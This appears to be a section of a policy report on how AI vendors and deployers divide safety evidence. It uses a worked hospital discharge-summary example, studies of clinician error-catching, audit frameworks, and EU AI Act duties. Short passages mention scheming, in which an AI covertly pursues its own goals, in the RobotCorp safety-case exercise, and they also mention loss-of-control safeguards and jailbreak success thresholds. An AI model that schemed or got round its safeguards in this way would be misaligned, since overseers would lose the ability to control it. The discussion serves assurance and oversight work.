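Some people want to extend the SOC approach to every company in the chain. Wickey Wang's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (Security Boulevard, May 2026) says that when an AI product fails now, the model company blames the product company's settings, the product company blames the enterprise that deployed it, and the enterprise blames undocumented changes by the team that installed it. The auditor then has to assess a system that four parties have worked on, with no record of who was responsible for what.

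An ISACA article of September 2025 divided duties among model providers, AI platforms and end users, by analogy with cloud computing and the roles in the EU AI Act. Wang agrees with this division but wants to add the implementation team as a fourth layer, because its developers design the workflow, check the outputs and sometimes release features without a security review. Wang also wants independent proof that each layer fulfills its duties. Model companies, for example, would have to produce the equivalent of a Type 2 SOC 2 report on how they develop and deploy their models, including their safety work.

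The case for requiring a report from each supplier is strongest in procurement. A hospital that buys a note-summarizing application has no standard way to assess the underlying model. With these reports, it would at least know which supplier to ask about each issue. The application company would also have to write down choices it might otherwise make casually, such as which outputs to filter.

Many of these companies already have SOC reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have them for the model layer. One layer up, Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026) covers Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, for the five months to 31 January 2026. The report is limited to security, availability and confidentiality, so a customer can't learn from it whether an agent might misread an instruction and cancel the wrong order. If the companies at every layer commissioned this kind of report, the hospital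 would have many documents about access and backups. Wang's proposal depends on reports that cover new subjects, and someone has to write the criteria for them.

SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to examine whether the customer operates the controls assigned to it, so Wang's post also somewhat overstates SOC reporting when it describes a system that requires audit evidence at each handoff. An enterprise that only uses AI has no buyers asking it for a report, and its implementation team has even less reason to commission one. These two layers are the closest to the patient, and they would be the last to get reports unless a law or contract required them.

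### Auditing the developer as a whole

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more demanding audits, in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers. It lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with information, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A vendor's SOC 2 report, by comparison, is mostly about information security.

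The proposed audit also has a wider scope. In a SOC 2 report, the provider describes a service it sells, and the auditor examines only what that description covers. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it, for example when its own staff use it. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who looked only at the product might find every control in order and miss a more capable, less well-guarded model already in use inside the company.

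The auditors would need deep access to do this. Besides reading documents and interviewing staff, they could examine the model's internal workings, the training process and records of how the company uses its computing power. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

Since auditors won't always get that much access, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much of an audit's conclusion rests on the company's word:

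| Level | What the auditor can conclude from | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider view of the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
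| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

SOC 2 has no comparable scale. Every SOC 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance, and readers can't easily tell how thorough the audit was. A stated level would help them, though it could become a marketing badge as easily as "SOC 2 certified" did. Brundage and colleagues propose other reforms, most of which would also help SOC auditing. They want a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They also want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

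The proposal requires more qualified auditors than there are now, and developers have to agree to the access. Its two highest levels, which would matter most if a developer were hiding something, still depend on unfinished research. A SOC 2+ engagement is much more modest, but an accounting firm can start one within a month. The two approaches could also complement each other, since Brundage and colleagues allow groups of firms to pool their expertise. Accountants might test the access controls while specialists test the model.

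One useful proposal for dividing evidence between vendor and deployer is that audit findings should expire. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically once an important one stopped being true. New models and serious incidents would trigger a fresh review, and software would monitor for smaller changes in between. A SOC 2 opinion also depends on assumptions about customers and subcontractors, but it stays in circulation even if one of those assumptions fails.

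This works well when the vendor can see whether an assumption still holds. For example, it knows when it has replaced a model. But if a finding assumes that a doctor reads every summary before treating the patient, someone at the hospital has to notice if doctors stop doing this and tell the vendor.

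## Dividing the safety evidence for one AI deployment: a worked example

When a patient leaves hospital, their other doctors receive a discharge summary that describes the stay and lists the medicines the patient should now take. Some hospitals have begun to let AI write the first draft. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a tool that Stanford tried in one patient care unit and found safe, with rare errors. According to TechTarget, the tool covered 384 discharges over ten weeks, and doctors used its text in 57% of them.

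Suppose a large hospital goes further and has a vendor's general-purpose model draft all its summaries, 10,000 a month, for clinicians to check and sign. The hazard is a serious medication error. For example, the doctors stop a blood thinner because the patient is bleeding, the draft still lists it, nobody notices, and the family doctor renews the prescription. The hospital connects the model to its own records system, so only the hospital and the vendor have to divide the evidence. All figures about the hospital are illustrative.

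### Working backwards from the claim

The vendor and the hospital can divide the work as the Treasury's ARC does, by starting from an objective and asking how it could still fail. They first agree on a safety claim, for instance that of 10,000 summaries signed in a month, no more than 10 on average contain a serious medication error from the model's draft. They also need to define "serious", for example as an error that could put the patient back in hospital if the next doctor acted on it.

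The vendor then states the conditions of use. It can't test its model on every kind of patient, so it specifies which records it did test. In this example, they are the records of adults on general medical wards with a complete electronic medication list. The claim doesn't cover children's records, partly because many of their doses depend on weight. The vendor also names the model version and the instructions the model receives with each record.

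The vendor's evidence shows how often the model makes a serious medication error on those records. Suppose the vendor examined 1,600 drafts and found three such errors, a rate of about 0.2%. The count may be low by chance, and at 95% confidence the true rate could be almost 0.5%, so the vendor claims a rate of at most 0.5%.

At that rate, 10,000 drafts contain up to 50 serious errors, and the hospital has to catch at least 40 of them for the claim to hold. The clinician's check therefore passes the necessity test and belongs on the list of deployer controls, the safeguards that the vendor's claim assumes the deployer operates. A filter that keeps children's records away from the model also belongs on the list. Encrypting the hospital's laptops is sensible but doesn't belong there, because the claim doesn't depend on it.

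The hospital then has to prove that its controls work. Its auditor should start from a list of every summary that left the hospital, not from the signed drafts.

Finally, the two parties list the events that void the claim and decide who has to report each one. The hospital knows when another ward starts using the model, but will find it much harder to notice if clinicians read the drafts less carefully in the eighth month than in the first.

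| Step | Entry for this hospital | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | Of 10,000 signed summaries a month, on average no more than 10 contain a serious medication error from the model's draft | Vendor and hospital together |
| Conditions of use | Adults on general medical wards with a complete electronic medication list; a named model version and instructions; a clinician checks every draft against the medication list | Vendor |
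| Vendor evidence | Serious medication errors in at most 0.5% of drafts, with the records tested, the reviewing standard and examples of the errors | Vendor |
| Deployer controls | The records system sends the model only the covered types of record and releases no summary until a clinician has checked it | Hospital |
| Deployer evidence | Logs for every summary released; a test showing that clinicians catch at least 80% of this model's serious medication errors | Hospital, which needs the vendor's help for the test |
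| Events that void the claim | New model version or instructions; new type of record; unchecked summaries; a change in how clinicians check; more errors than claimed | Whichever party can see the event |

### How the errors add up

The following formula connects the two parties' evidence:

**Errors reaching patients = N × p × (1 − c × d)**

The model writes *N* drafts, and a share *p* of them contain a serious medication error, so it produces *N* × *p* errors. Clinicians check a share *c* of the drafts and catch a share *d* of the errors in the drafts they check. They therefore remove a share *c* × *d* of all the errors, and the rest reach patients.

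| Situation | p | c | d | Errors reaching patients each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as claimed | 0.5% | 1 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Half the drafts go unchecked | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 30 |
| The hospital adds untested record types | 2% | 1 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Untested record types and half the drafts unchecked | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 120 |
| The errors are more plausible | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 | 25 |

Skipping half the checks triples the number of errors, and using the model on untested records quadruples it, so doing both multiplies it by twelve. A hospital could easily do both if it extended the model to its children's ward during a busy winter.

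The formula assumes that errors are as common in the unchecked drafts as in the checked ones. If clinicians skip the longest and most complicated summaries, the unchecked half might contain 40 of the 50 errors. Then 42 errors would reach patients instead of 30.

A more accurate model can also let more errors reach patients. Suppose an update halves *p* to 0.25%, but the remaining errors are more plausible, so *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Then 12.5 errors a month reach patients instead of 10, even though the vendor can truthfully report that its model makes half as many errors.

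### Two true reports and a missing number

Suppose an auditor examines each party. The vendor's auditor confirms that the error rate on the tested records is at most 0.5%. The hospital's auditor confirms that a clinician checked and signed all 10,000 drafts. Both reports are true, but the claim also requires clinicians to catch 80% of the errors, and nobody has measured whether they do. At an error rate of 0.5%, if clinicians catch only half the errors, 25 a month reach patients and both reports are still accurate.

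In the chain from cloud host to hospital, a check was missing. Here, everyone performs their control, but nobody knows how well one of those controls works.

Neither the vendor nor the hospital can easily find out alone what share of errors clinicians catch. The vendor usually doesn't see what clinicians change in a draft. The hospital sees their corrections, but an error that a clinician missed looks like any other line in a signed summary. If the hospital counts 25 corrected errors in a month, its clinicians may have caught half of 50 errors or 80% of about 31.

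The other figures are less reliable than an audit report might suggest. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. All three processed the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations, and 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one verified failure, with many of the failures in allergy and medication information. This isn't an estimate of *p*, because the notes weren't discharge summaries and many kinds of failure counted. But the count depended heavily on the reviewing standard. The same AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A vendor's error rate of 0.5% is therefore of little use to the hospital unless it knows what standard the vendor applied.

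Small studies can't settle the matter either. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* covered 100 hospital stays. One of the AI-written narratives scored 4 or more on a 0-to-7 scale of potential harm, and none of the doctors' did. One in 100 is compatible with a true rate of 0.5% or 2%, which for this hospital would mean 10 or 40 errors a month.

A signature is also weak evidence of a check. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted visit notes unchanged. They may have read some of those notes closely and found nothing to fix, but the edit log doesn't record whether they did. Close reading also takes time. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, mentions simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate,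 10,000 drafts a month would take 750 hours, so the hospital has a strong reason to accept quick signatures as checks.

### How well clinicians catch errors

The most encouraging figure is from *For the record*, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This suggests that reviewers caught about 88% of them. They may catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, which usually read well, than of misheard words, which often make a sentence read oddly.

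*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a study closer to the hospital's situation. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. The drafts contained one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

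Five out of six is 83%, close to the assumed 80%, but it is based on a single error. The physicians had also written up the same patients shortly before, which probably made an imaginary splint easier to spot. They took a median of 32 seconds per note with the AI drafts, compared with 69.5 seconds by hand.

Song and colleagues also found that raters who didn't know which notes had been edited scored the untouched drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited notes, 4.45 against 4.38 out of 5. Clinicians may therefore add a few errors when they edit, a possibility the formula ignores.

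Omissions seem harder to catch than false statements, because the reader has to notice what is missing. They may also be common in discharge summaries. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. They found the AI's summaries about as correct as the doctors' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI's summaries and 95.5% of the doctors'.

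*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many omissions reviewers find with and without software that flags sentences in the patient's record that a summary should probably have included. In 75 reviews by three clinicians who also co-wrote the paper, the reviewers found 50.4% of the omissions without the software and 60.3% with it. The paper's headline figure is 79.0%, but this also counts omissions that the software flagged and the clinician didn't find. The hospital should use 60.3%, since a flag that nobody acts on doesn't correct the summary. The formula gives about 20 errors a month with 60.3%, compared with about 10 with 79.0%.

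The software also creates work for clinicians. On one set of discharge summaries, it had to flag 66% of the sentences in the source records, or 236 per patient, to meet its target for missed omissions. Rereading that much of the record has little advantage over rereading all of it.

Clinicians may also trust a polished draft too much (automation bias). In *Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025), ten residents (doctors in specialist training) at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, edited summaries under time pressure, and eight hospital doctors evaluated the results. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that the residents changed a smaller share of the AI's text than of other doctors' text, but the evaluators flagged more inaccuracies in the summaries that had started as AI drafts. NYU Langone then added links from each fact in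 an AI summary to its source. These should help a clinician find a wrong dose, but not a drug missing from the summary, because it would have no link.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a more drastic result. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Rating a mammogram differs from checking a medication list, but the experiment shows how far a plausible wrong answer can lower *d*.

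The table puts these results into the formula, with 50 errors a month and every draft checked. None of the studies measured serious medication errors in discharge summaries, so the last column shows only how much depends on the unknown figure.

| Source | What the reader had to catch | Share caught | Errors reaching patients each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| *For the record* | Significant speech-recognition errors | About 88% | 6 |
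| Song and colleagues | One invented treatment | 83% | 8 |
| Bedi and colleagues, with flags | Omissions | 60.3% | 20 |
| Bedi and colleagues, without flags | Omissions | 50.4% | 25 |
| *Augmentation or erosion?* | Wrong ratings of mammograms | 20% to 46% | 27 to 40 |

Having a second model check the drafts might not solve the hospital's problem, because AI checkers often miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI checkers on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight designs, the checker gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The checker did better when it listed the facts from the consultation and looked for each one in the note, but their best method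 still caught only 36.9% of the omissions.

A checker that Fox and colleagues already used in production was instructed not to count omissions as errors. A vendor that measures its error rate with such a checker could report no errors in a summary that omits half the patient's drugs.

### A joint test

The hospital needs to know what share of this model's serious medication errors its own clinicians catch in their ordinary work. The vendor knows what errors the model makes, and the hospital has the clinicians, so they have to test this together.

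Planting errors is quicker than waiting for real ones. At an error rate of 0.5%, someone would have to recheck 20,000 drafts against the patients' records to find 100 errors. The vendor supplies examples of mistakes its model made in testing, with their frequencies, and hospital staff reproduce them in drafts about the hospital's own patients. If staff invented the errors instead, they might choose ones that are too easy to spot, such as a dose a hundred times too high, and the test would then overstate how well clinicians catch errors.

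Before the test, both parties need a written standard for what counts as serious. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details, their agreement was little better than chance, at 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With a written standard, two graders reached 0.66, although the graders and the details had also changed.

The test also needs a reliable answer key, and old summaries by doctors aren't reliable enough. When Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, their AI auditors found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The hospital's pharmacists could instead compile the correct medication list from the original orders.

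Planting an omission is hard because clinical notes often state the same fact more than once. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, and 55 failed verification, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Someone therefore has to check each planted omission before a clinician sees the draft.

The hospital then spreads 100 planted errors over a month's 10,000 drafts. The clinicians know that such tests take place, but not when or in which drafts. Whatever the clinician does, the records system has to restore the correct text before the summary leaves the hospital, and the hospital's ethics committee would presumably want proof that it does. A safer option is to use past patients' records in a separate test system. But the clinicians would then know it was a test and would probably read more carefully, so the hospital should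 treat that result as an upper estimate.

If the clinicians catch 80 of the 100 errors, the true share they catch is probably between 71% and 87%, so between 7 and 14 errors a month probably reach patients. To show at 95% confidence that they catch more than 80%, they would have to catch at least 87 of the 100.

The hospital should report separate catch rates for missing drugs and wrong doses. Clinicians who catch 95% of wrong doses and 65% of missing drugs catch 80% overall if the two are equally common. If the vendor then updates the model so that most of its remaining errors are missing drugs, the overall figure falls, although the clinicians work as before. The result is therefore valid only for this model version and these clinicians. The hospital should also count the correct entries that clinicians changed to wrong ones.

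The hospital could instead recheck signed summaries and count the errors that remain, which measures the whole claim directly but takes a large sample. To support a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would have to recheck about 3,000 signed summaries and find no serious errors. In Stanford's pilot, doctors used the AI's text in only about 219 discharges, so even finding no serious errors in those would not rule out a rate of 1.4%. Also, if too many errors remained, rechecking wouldn't show whether the model made more than claimed or the clinicians caught fewer.

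An outside examiner could supervise the test and keep the answer key. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose a process in which outside assessors use a matrix to set out each party's responsibilities at each stage, then interview everyone from managers to end users. The matrix could specify who plants the errors and who counts how many are caught. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't establish whether a good process causes good results, so the hospital would still need the test.

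### Component safety cases

Makers of railway and car parts face a similar problem, because other companies build their parts into systems that can kill people. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI vendors follow those industries and supply a component safety case, which is a safety argument for the model as part of other people's systems.

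The vendor would state the conditions under which its claim holds and the obligations of the integrator, the company that builds the model into its own system. The railway standard EN 50129 calls these "safety application conditions", and the car industry's ISO 26262 has similar "assumptions of use". The vendor would also describe how the model can fail and analyse its reliability, so that integrators don't have to discover the hazards themselves. It would publish capability tests to help integrators judge what their controls would face if the model acted against them. The test results would apply only to an identified configuration.

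Barrett and colleagues reached this recommendation by trying to work without such a document. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. One danger is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own goals. Google DeepMind had published a safety case on scheming, and the team tried to use it as RobotCorp's evidence about the model.

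The case covered only Google's internal use of the model and relied on Google's own oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The case also ruled out only severe harm, which the team took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses below $10 million. Both DeepMind's researchers and outside reviewers had raised objections that nobody had resolved.

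A vendor could avoid some of these problems by proving that its model is incapable of serious harm in any setting. Barrett and colleagues expect that argument to stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no published safety case arguing that a model is safe everywhere because its goals are sound. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and prove that those controls work, which Barrett and colleagues found difficult even for an imaginary company. They consider this a major structural problem for a technology with millions of deployers.

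The discharge summaries lead to much the same conclusion as RobotCorp, although RobotCorp is a single invented example and the team tested only one vendor's case. Safety application conditions resemble a list of complementary user entity controls (CUECs). The hospital's CUEC list would include checking each draft. If the hospital also had a reliability analysis, it could work out that its clinicians need to catch 80% of the errors and would know which errors to look for, but it would still have to measure whether the clinicians catch that many.

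### Whether vendors state their assumptions

Vendors rarely state their assumptions, even for the most serious risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company states the assumptions on which its safeguards against losing control of an AI depend. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this criterion. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%, because it acknowledged that such safeguards rest on assumptions, for example about what the model is inclined to do. It didn't list the assumptions behind each safeguard.

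This criterion covers vendors' own safeguards, not deployers' duties, and the policies don't deal with medication errors, so the scores don't show how often vendors tell customers what to do. Still, a vendor that hasn't written down what its own safeguards depend on is unlikely to give a hospital a complete list of conditions.

None of the companies scored above 10% for setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). A hospital would need a similar figure for medication errors to calculate how many its clinicians have to catch.

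Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments each company makes in the documents, and point out that actual practice may differ. Even if a vendor has a careful list of assumptions in its internal files, that list doesn't help the hospital, which has to design its checks from what the vendor gives it.

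## Ways to make deployers operate and prove their controls

Even if a vendor gives its customers a complete list of the conditions its safety claim depends on, the list alone does not oblige them to meet those conditions. A complementary user entity control (CUEC) is an assumption in the provider's document, and customers have no duty to operate the control unless a contract or law requires it.

The way accountants draw up the list can widen this gap. According to Wolf & Company, the auditor asks the provider's managers what they expect of customers, then reads the contracts and user guides. Expectations that those documents don't state explicitly usually become CUECs, so the provider may end up listing tasks its customers never agreed to.

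Hiring makes a good test case, because both vendors' terms and EU law treat it as a high-risk use of AI. Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on a vendor's model, and a large employer uses it to sort 6,000 job applications a month. The tool recommends rejecting 5,000 of them. The safety claim assumes that a recruiter reviews each recommended rejection and overturns the wrong ones. (The figures are illustrative.) There are at least five ways to make the employer do this:

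| Method | Who checks the employer | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The vendor, if anyone | Very little until there is a dispute | Nobody looks until someone complains |
| Technical enforcement | The software, every time | Engineering work, and customers who dislike the restriction | It can force a click but not attention |
| Responsibility matrix with an assessment | An assessor, or the employer itself | A yearly assessment of every customer | It records who does a task, not how well |
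| Audit of the deployer | An independent auditor | The most per deployer | The auditor's client may prefer not to know |
| Law | A public authority | Compliance staff and public inspectors | Late dates and vague duties |

### Contract terms

The employer has probably already agreed to review the rejections. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* counts screening and ranking job candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before the employer acts on it, and the employer must tell the applicant about the AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" and name employment as one such area.

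An employer that sends rejections nobody has read therefore breaks its agreement, and the vendor may end its access. But the vendor is unlikely to find out. Anthropic enforces its policy by monitoring how customers use its products, and mentions no inspections of deployers. Monitoring can show the tool's prompts and the model's responses. Only the employer's or the software company's systems can show whether a recruiter then read the application or clicked through 200 in an hour.

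Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit their applications for review and wait for approval. Two weeks after it dropped the wait, it also stopped requiring registration and said it would monitor for violations instead. It still requires prior approval in a few cases, such as national security uses and platforms that give third parties direct access to its models. So a vendor can vet some deployers in advance, but probably not all of them.

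The terms also change. Anthropic's earlier *Usage Policy Update* limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, but it exempts internal drafting and summarizing that isn't the final recommendation. A hospital whose clinicians sign AI-drafted discharge summaries might reasonably claim that exemption, although it seems to hold only as long as the clinicians actually check the drafts.

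Neither policy specifies how many bad recommendations the reviewer must catch. A vendor that wanted evidence could require a monthly log of reviewed and overturned recommendations, and a right to inspect. That would cost more, and a large customer with a choice of vendors could refuse.

### Technical enforcement

A provider can build the control into its product, as Snowflake eventually did with a second proof of identity at sign-in. The control then belongs to the provider, whose auditor can test it. In the hiring example, the software company could make its tool withhold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application and entered a reason. The model vendor couldn't do this, because a company can enforce a step only in work that passes through its software, and the vendor never handles the rejection letters.

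Anthropic asks deployers to use the same approach for machines. If its model controls equipment that could injure someone, the equipment itself or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output must enforce limits on things like speed, force or dose. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The deployer still has to install these limits, but an inspector can test a speed limiter in an afternoon, much more easily than a recruiter's reading habits.

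A vendor can also keep a control on by default and relax it for customers it has vetted. Anthropic blocks some outputs in real time, but customers with a legitimate need can apply for adjusted safeguards through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic then has to examine only the customers who ask for an exception.

However, requiring a review doesn't ensure that it is done well. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 recommended rejections are wrong. If recruiters review half of the 5,000 and catch 80% of the errors in that half, they catch 40 and 60 wrong rejections remain. If the software company then makes review compulsory and the recruiters take as much care as before, only 20 remain. But if the doubled workload makes them hurry and they catch only 40%, 60 still remain, even though the log shows that they reviewed all 5,000.

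### A matrix with an assessment behind it

In card payments, the same standard, PCI DSS, covers both the providers that store or process card data and their customers, the shops that take cards. It comes from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card companies founded. According to the standard's text, as copied in WithPCI's *12.8.1 A list of all third-party service providers (TPSPs)*, using a compliant provider doesn't make the shop compliant.

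According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How is an entity's PCI DSS compliance impacted by using third-party service*, the shop must instead investigate its providers, have suitable agreements with them, and work out which requirements apply to each side. The shop must also monitor whether the providers comply, at least every 12 months according to AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*. The provider must acknowledge in writing its responsibility for the security of the card data it handles. The Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 to v4.0.1 Summary of Changes* (2024) clarifies that the provider must also give customers documentation of who is responsible for what if its service meets some of their requirements or could affect the security of their card data.

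A responsibility matrix can document the division by listing every applicable requirement and marking each as the customer's, the provider's or shared. The two sides have to agree on who does which part of each shared requirement. An assessor examines the shop's records of this division and interviews its staff. The standard's guidance, as WithPCI reproduces it, says it is "inevitable" that each side will assume the other is responsible if they lack a shared understanding. The missing file check in the chain from cloud host to hospital was this kind of gap.

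This matrix makes unassigned tasks easier to spot than a list of CUECs does. A provider writes its CUECs from its own objectives, so it can shorten the list by promising less. The rows of a PCI matrix come from a standard that neither side wrote, so if the provider drops a task, the row remains and the shop can see that someone must do it.

The matrix also has the backing of card companies and the banks that handle shops' card payments. They can demand proof of compliance and ultimately stop a shop from taking cards. Even so, many smaller shops only fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. No single body has similar power over everyone who deploys AI, though an insurer or a professional regulator might have it in one industry.

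FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, also uses a customer responsibility matrix. The cloud provider states what each customer agency must do itself for the controls in the government's security catalogue. The provider might supply the sign-in system, for example, while the agency decides who gets an account. The agency then needs its own authorization to use the service, and a named agency official must accept the remaining risk. An agency can still mistake a shared control for one that the provider handles entirely.

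In an AI matrix, a row such as "Recruiter reviews rejections: employer" would show who does the work but not how well they must do it. The matrix would need at least two more columns, one for the performance the safety claim requires and one for the record that proves that performance.

### Auditing the deployer

An auditor could examine the employer directly, as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix calls for every year. The Alliance tells the auditor to check that the people who run the AI systems don't influence the assessment, and that the audit schedule reflects how risky each use is. The auditor also interviews staff about how they keep their assurance current after a vendor updates or retrains its model. If the employer has put off fixing a problem, the auditor looks for a record that somebody formally accepted the risk.

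If a vendor has 10,000 high-risk deployers and each audit costs $20,000, auditing all of them would cost $200 million a year. A random sample of 300 would cost $6 million, and if all 300 passed, the vendor could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its deployers fail. That is useful evidence about deployers in general, but it doesn't protect applicants at a failing employer outside the sample. Since each deployer has only a 3% chance of an audit in a given year, the penalty for failing would have to be heavy to change deployers' behaviour.

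Who chooses the auditor also matters. A deployer that chooses its own has the same reason to prefer a lenient one as Delve's clients had. A vendor has a reason to choose a lenient one too, because it risks losing a paying customer whenever the auditor finds a failure. An industry body or a regulator could instead draw the sample and assign the auditors, and a levy on vendors or deployers could pay for this.

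### How the EU AI Act links vendor and deployer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to turning a list of CUECs into law. In the Act's terms, the model vendor provides a general-purpose AI model, the software company provides a high-risk AI system, and the employer is the deployer. Information is supposed to pass down this chain and become a duty for the employer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a model vendor must give companies that want to build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. Vendors of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk under the EU AI Act. The minimum required documentation, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, includes the vendor's acceptable use policy.

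Vendors can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Model Documentation Form* marks which items go to companies that build on the model and which go only to the authorities. The software company receives the use policy, a description of intended or restricted uses (200 words recommended), and a list of the kinds of system the model does or doesn't suit. The form has no field for error rates. The vendor's account of how it dealt with biases in its training data goes only to the authorities, on request, although a company that ranks job applicants would very much want it. If the software company asks for more information that it needs, signatories must supply it within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, though they may protect trade secrets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the code.

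The European Commission's *Article 25* also requires the software company and the vendor to specify, in a written agreement, what information, technical access and other help the vendor will provide. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that the Act doesn't say what this information should be. That lets companies tailor the agreement to each case, but a vendor that finds the duty too uncertain may stop selling to companies in high-risk fields. Some vendors may not know they are involved. An AI agent might call a web search service while it runs, and the search company has no way to tell that its results are being used in a hiring decision.

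The software company then writes instructions for the employer. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to state how accurate the system is, what circumstances could make it less accurate or create risks, and what human oversight it needs. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups of people.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to follow those instructions. If they call for a recruiter to review each rejection, for example, the employer must by law arrange this. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide about them. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must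 stop using the system and inform the software company and the authorities. Article 26 doesn't require an independent audit, however, and it lets the employer decide how to organize the oversight.

Most of this doesn't apply yet. An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the old and new dates:

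| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53: the model vendor's documentation | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, already applies |
| Articles 13, 25 and 26 for uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 25 and 26 for AI safety components in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So today the model vendor must inform the software company, but the Act doesn't yet require the employer to review anything. Even after December 2027, the rules won't apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside a recruitment tool would always count as a significant change.

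The Omnibus also strengthened the duties companies owe each other. If the employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants instead of the recruitment tool, it changes the chatbot's purpose and, under Article 25, becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then help, which under the amended text includes disclosing known limitations and failure modes, where relevant, and giving access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine a company that doesn't. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. It could do so in one sentence of its terms of use, which would leave the employer with all of a provider's duties and much less of the information.

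### When a control should return to the vendor

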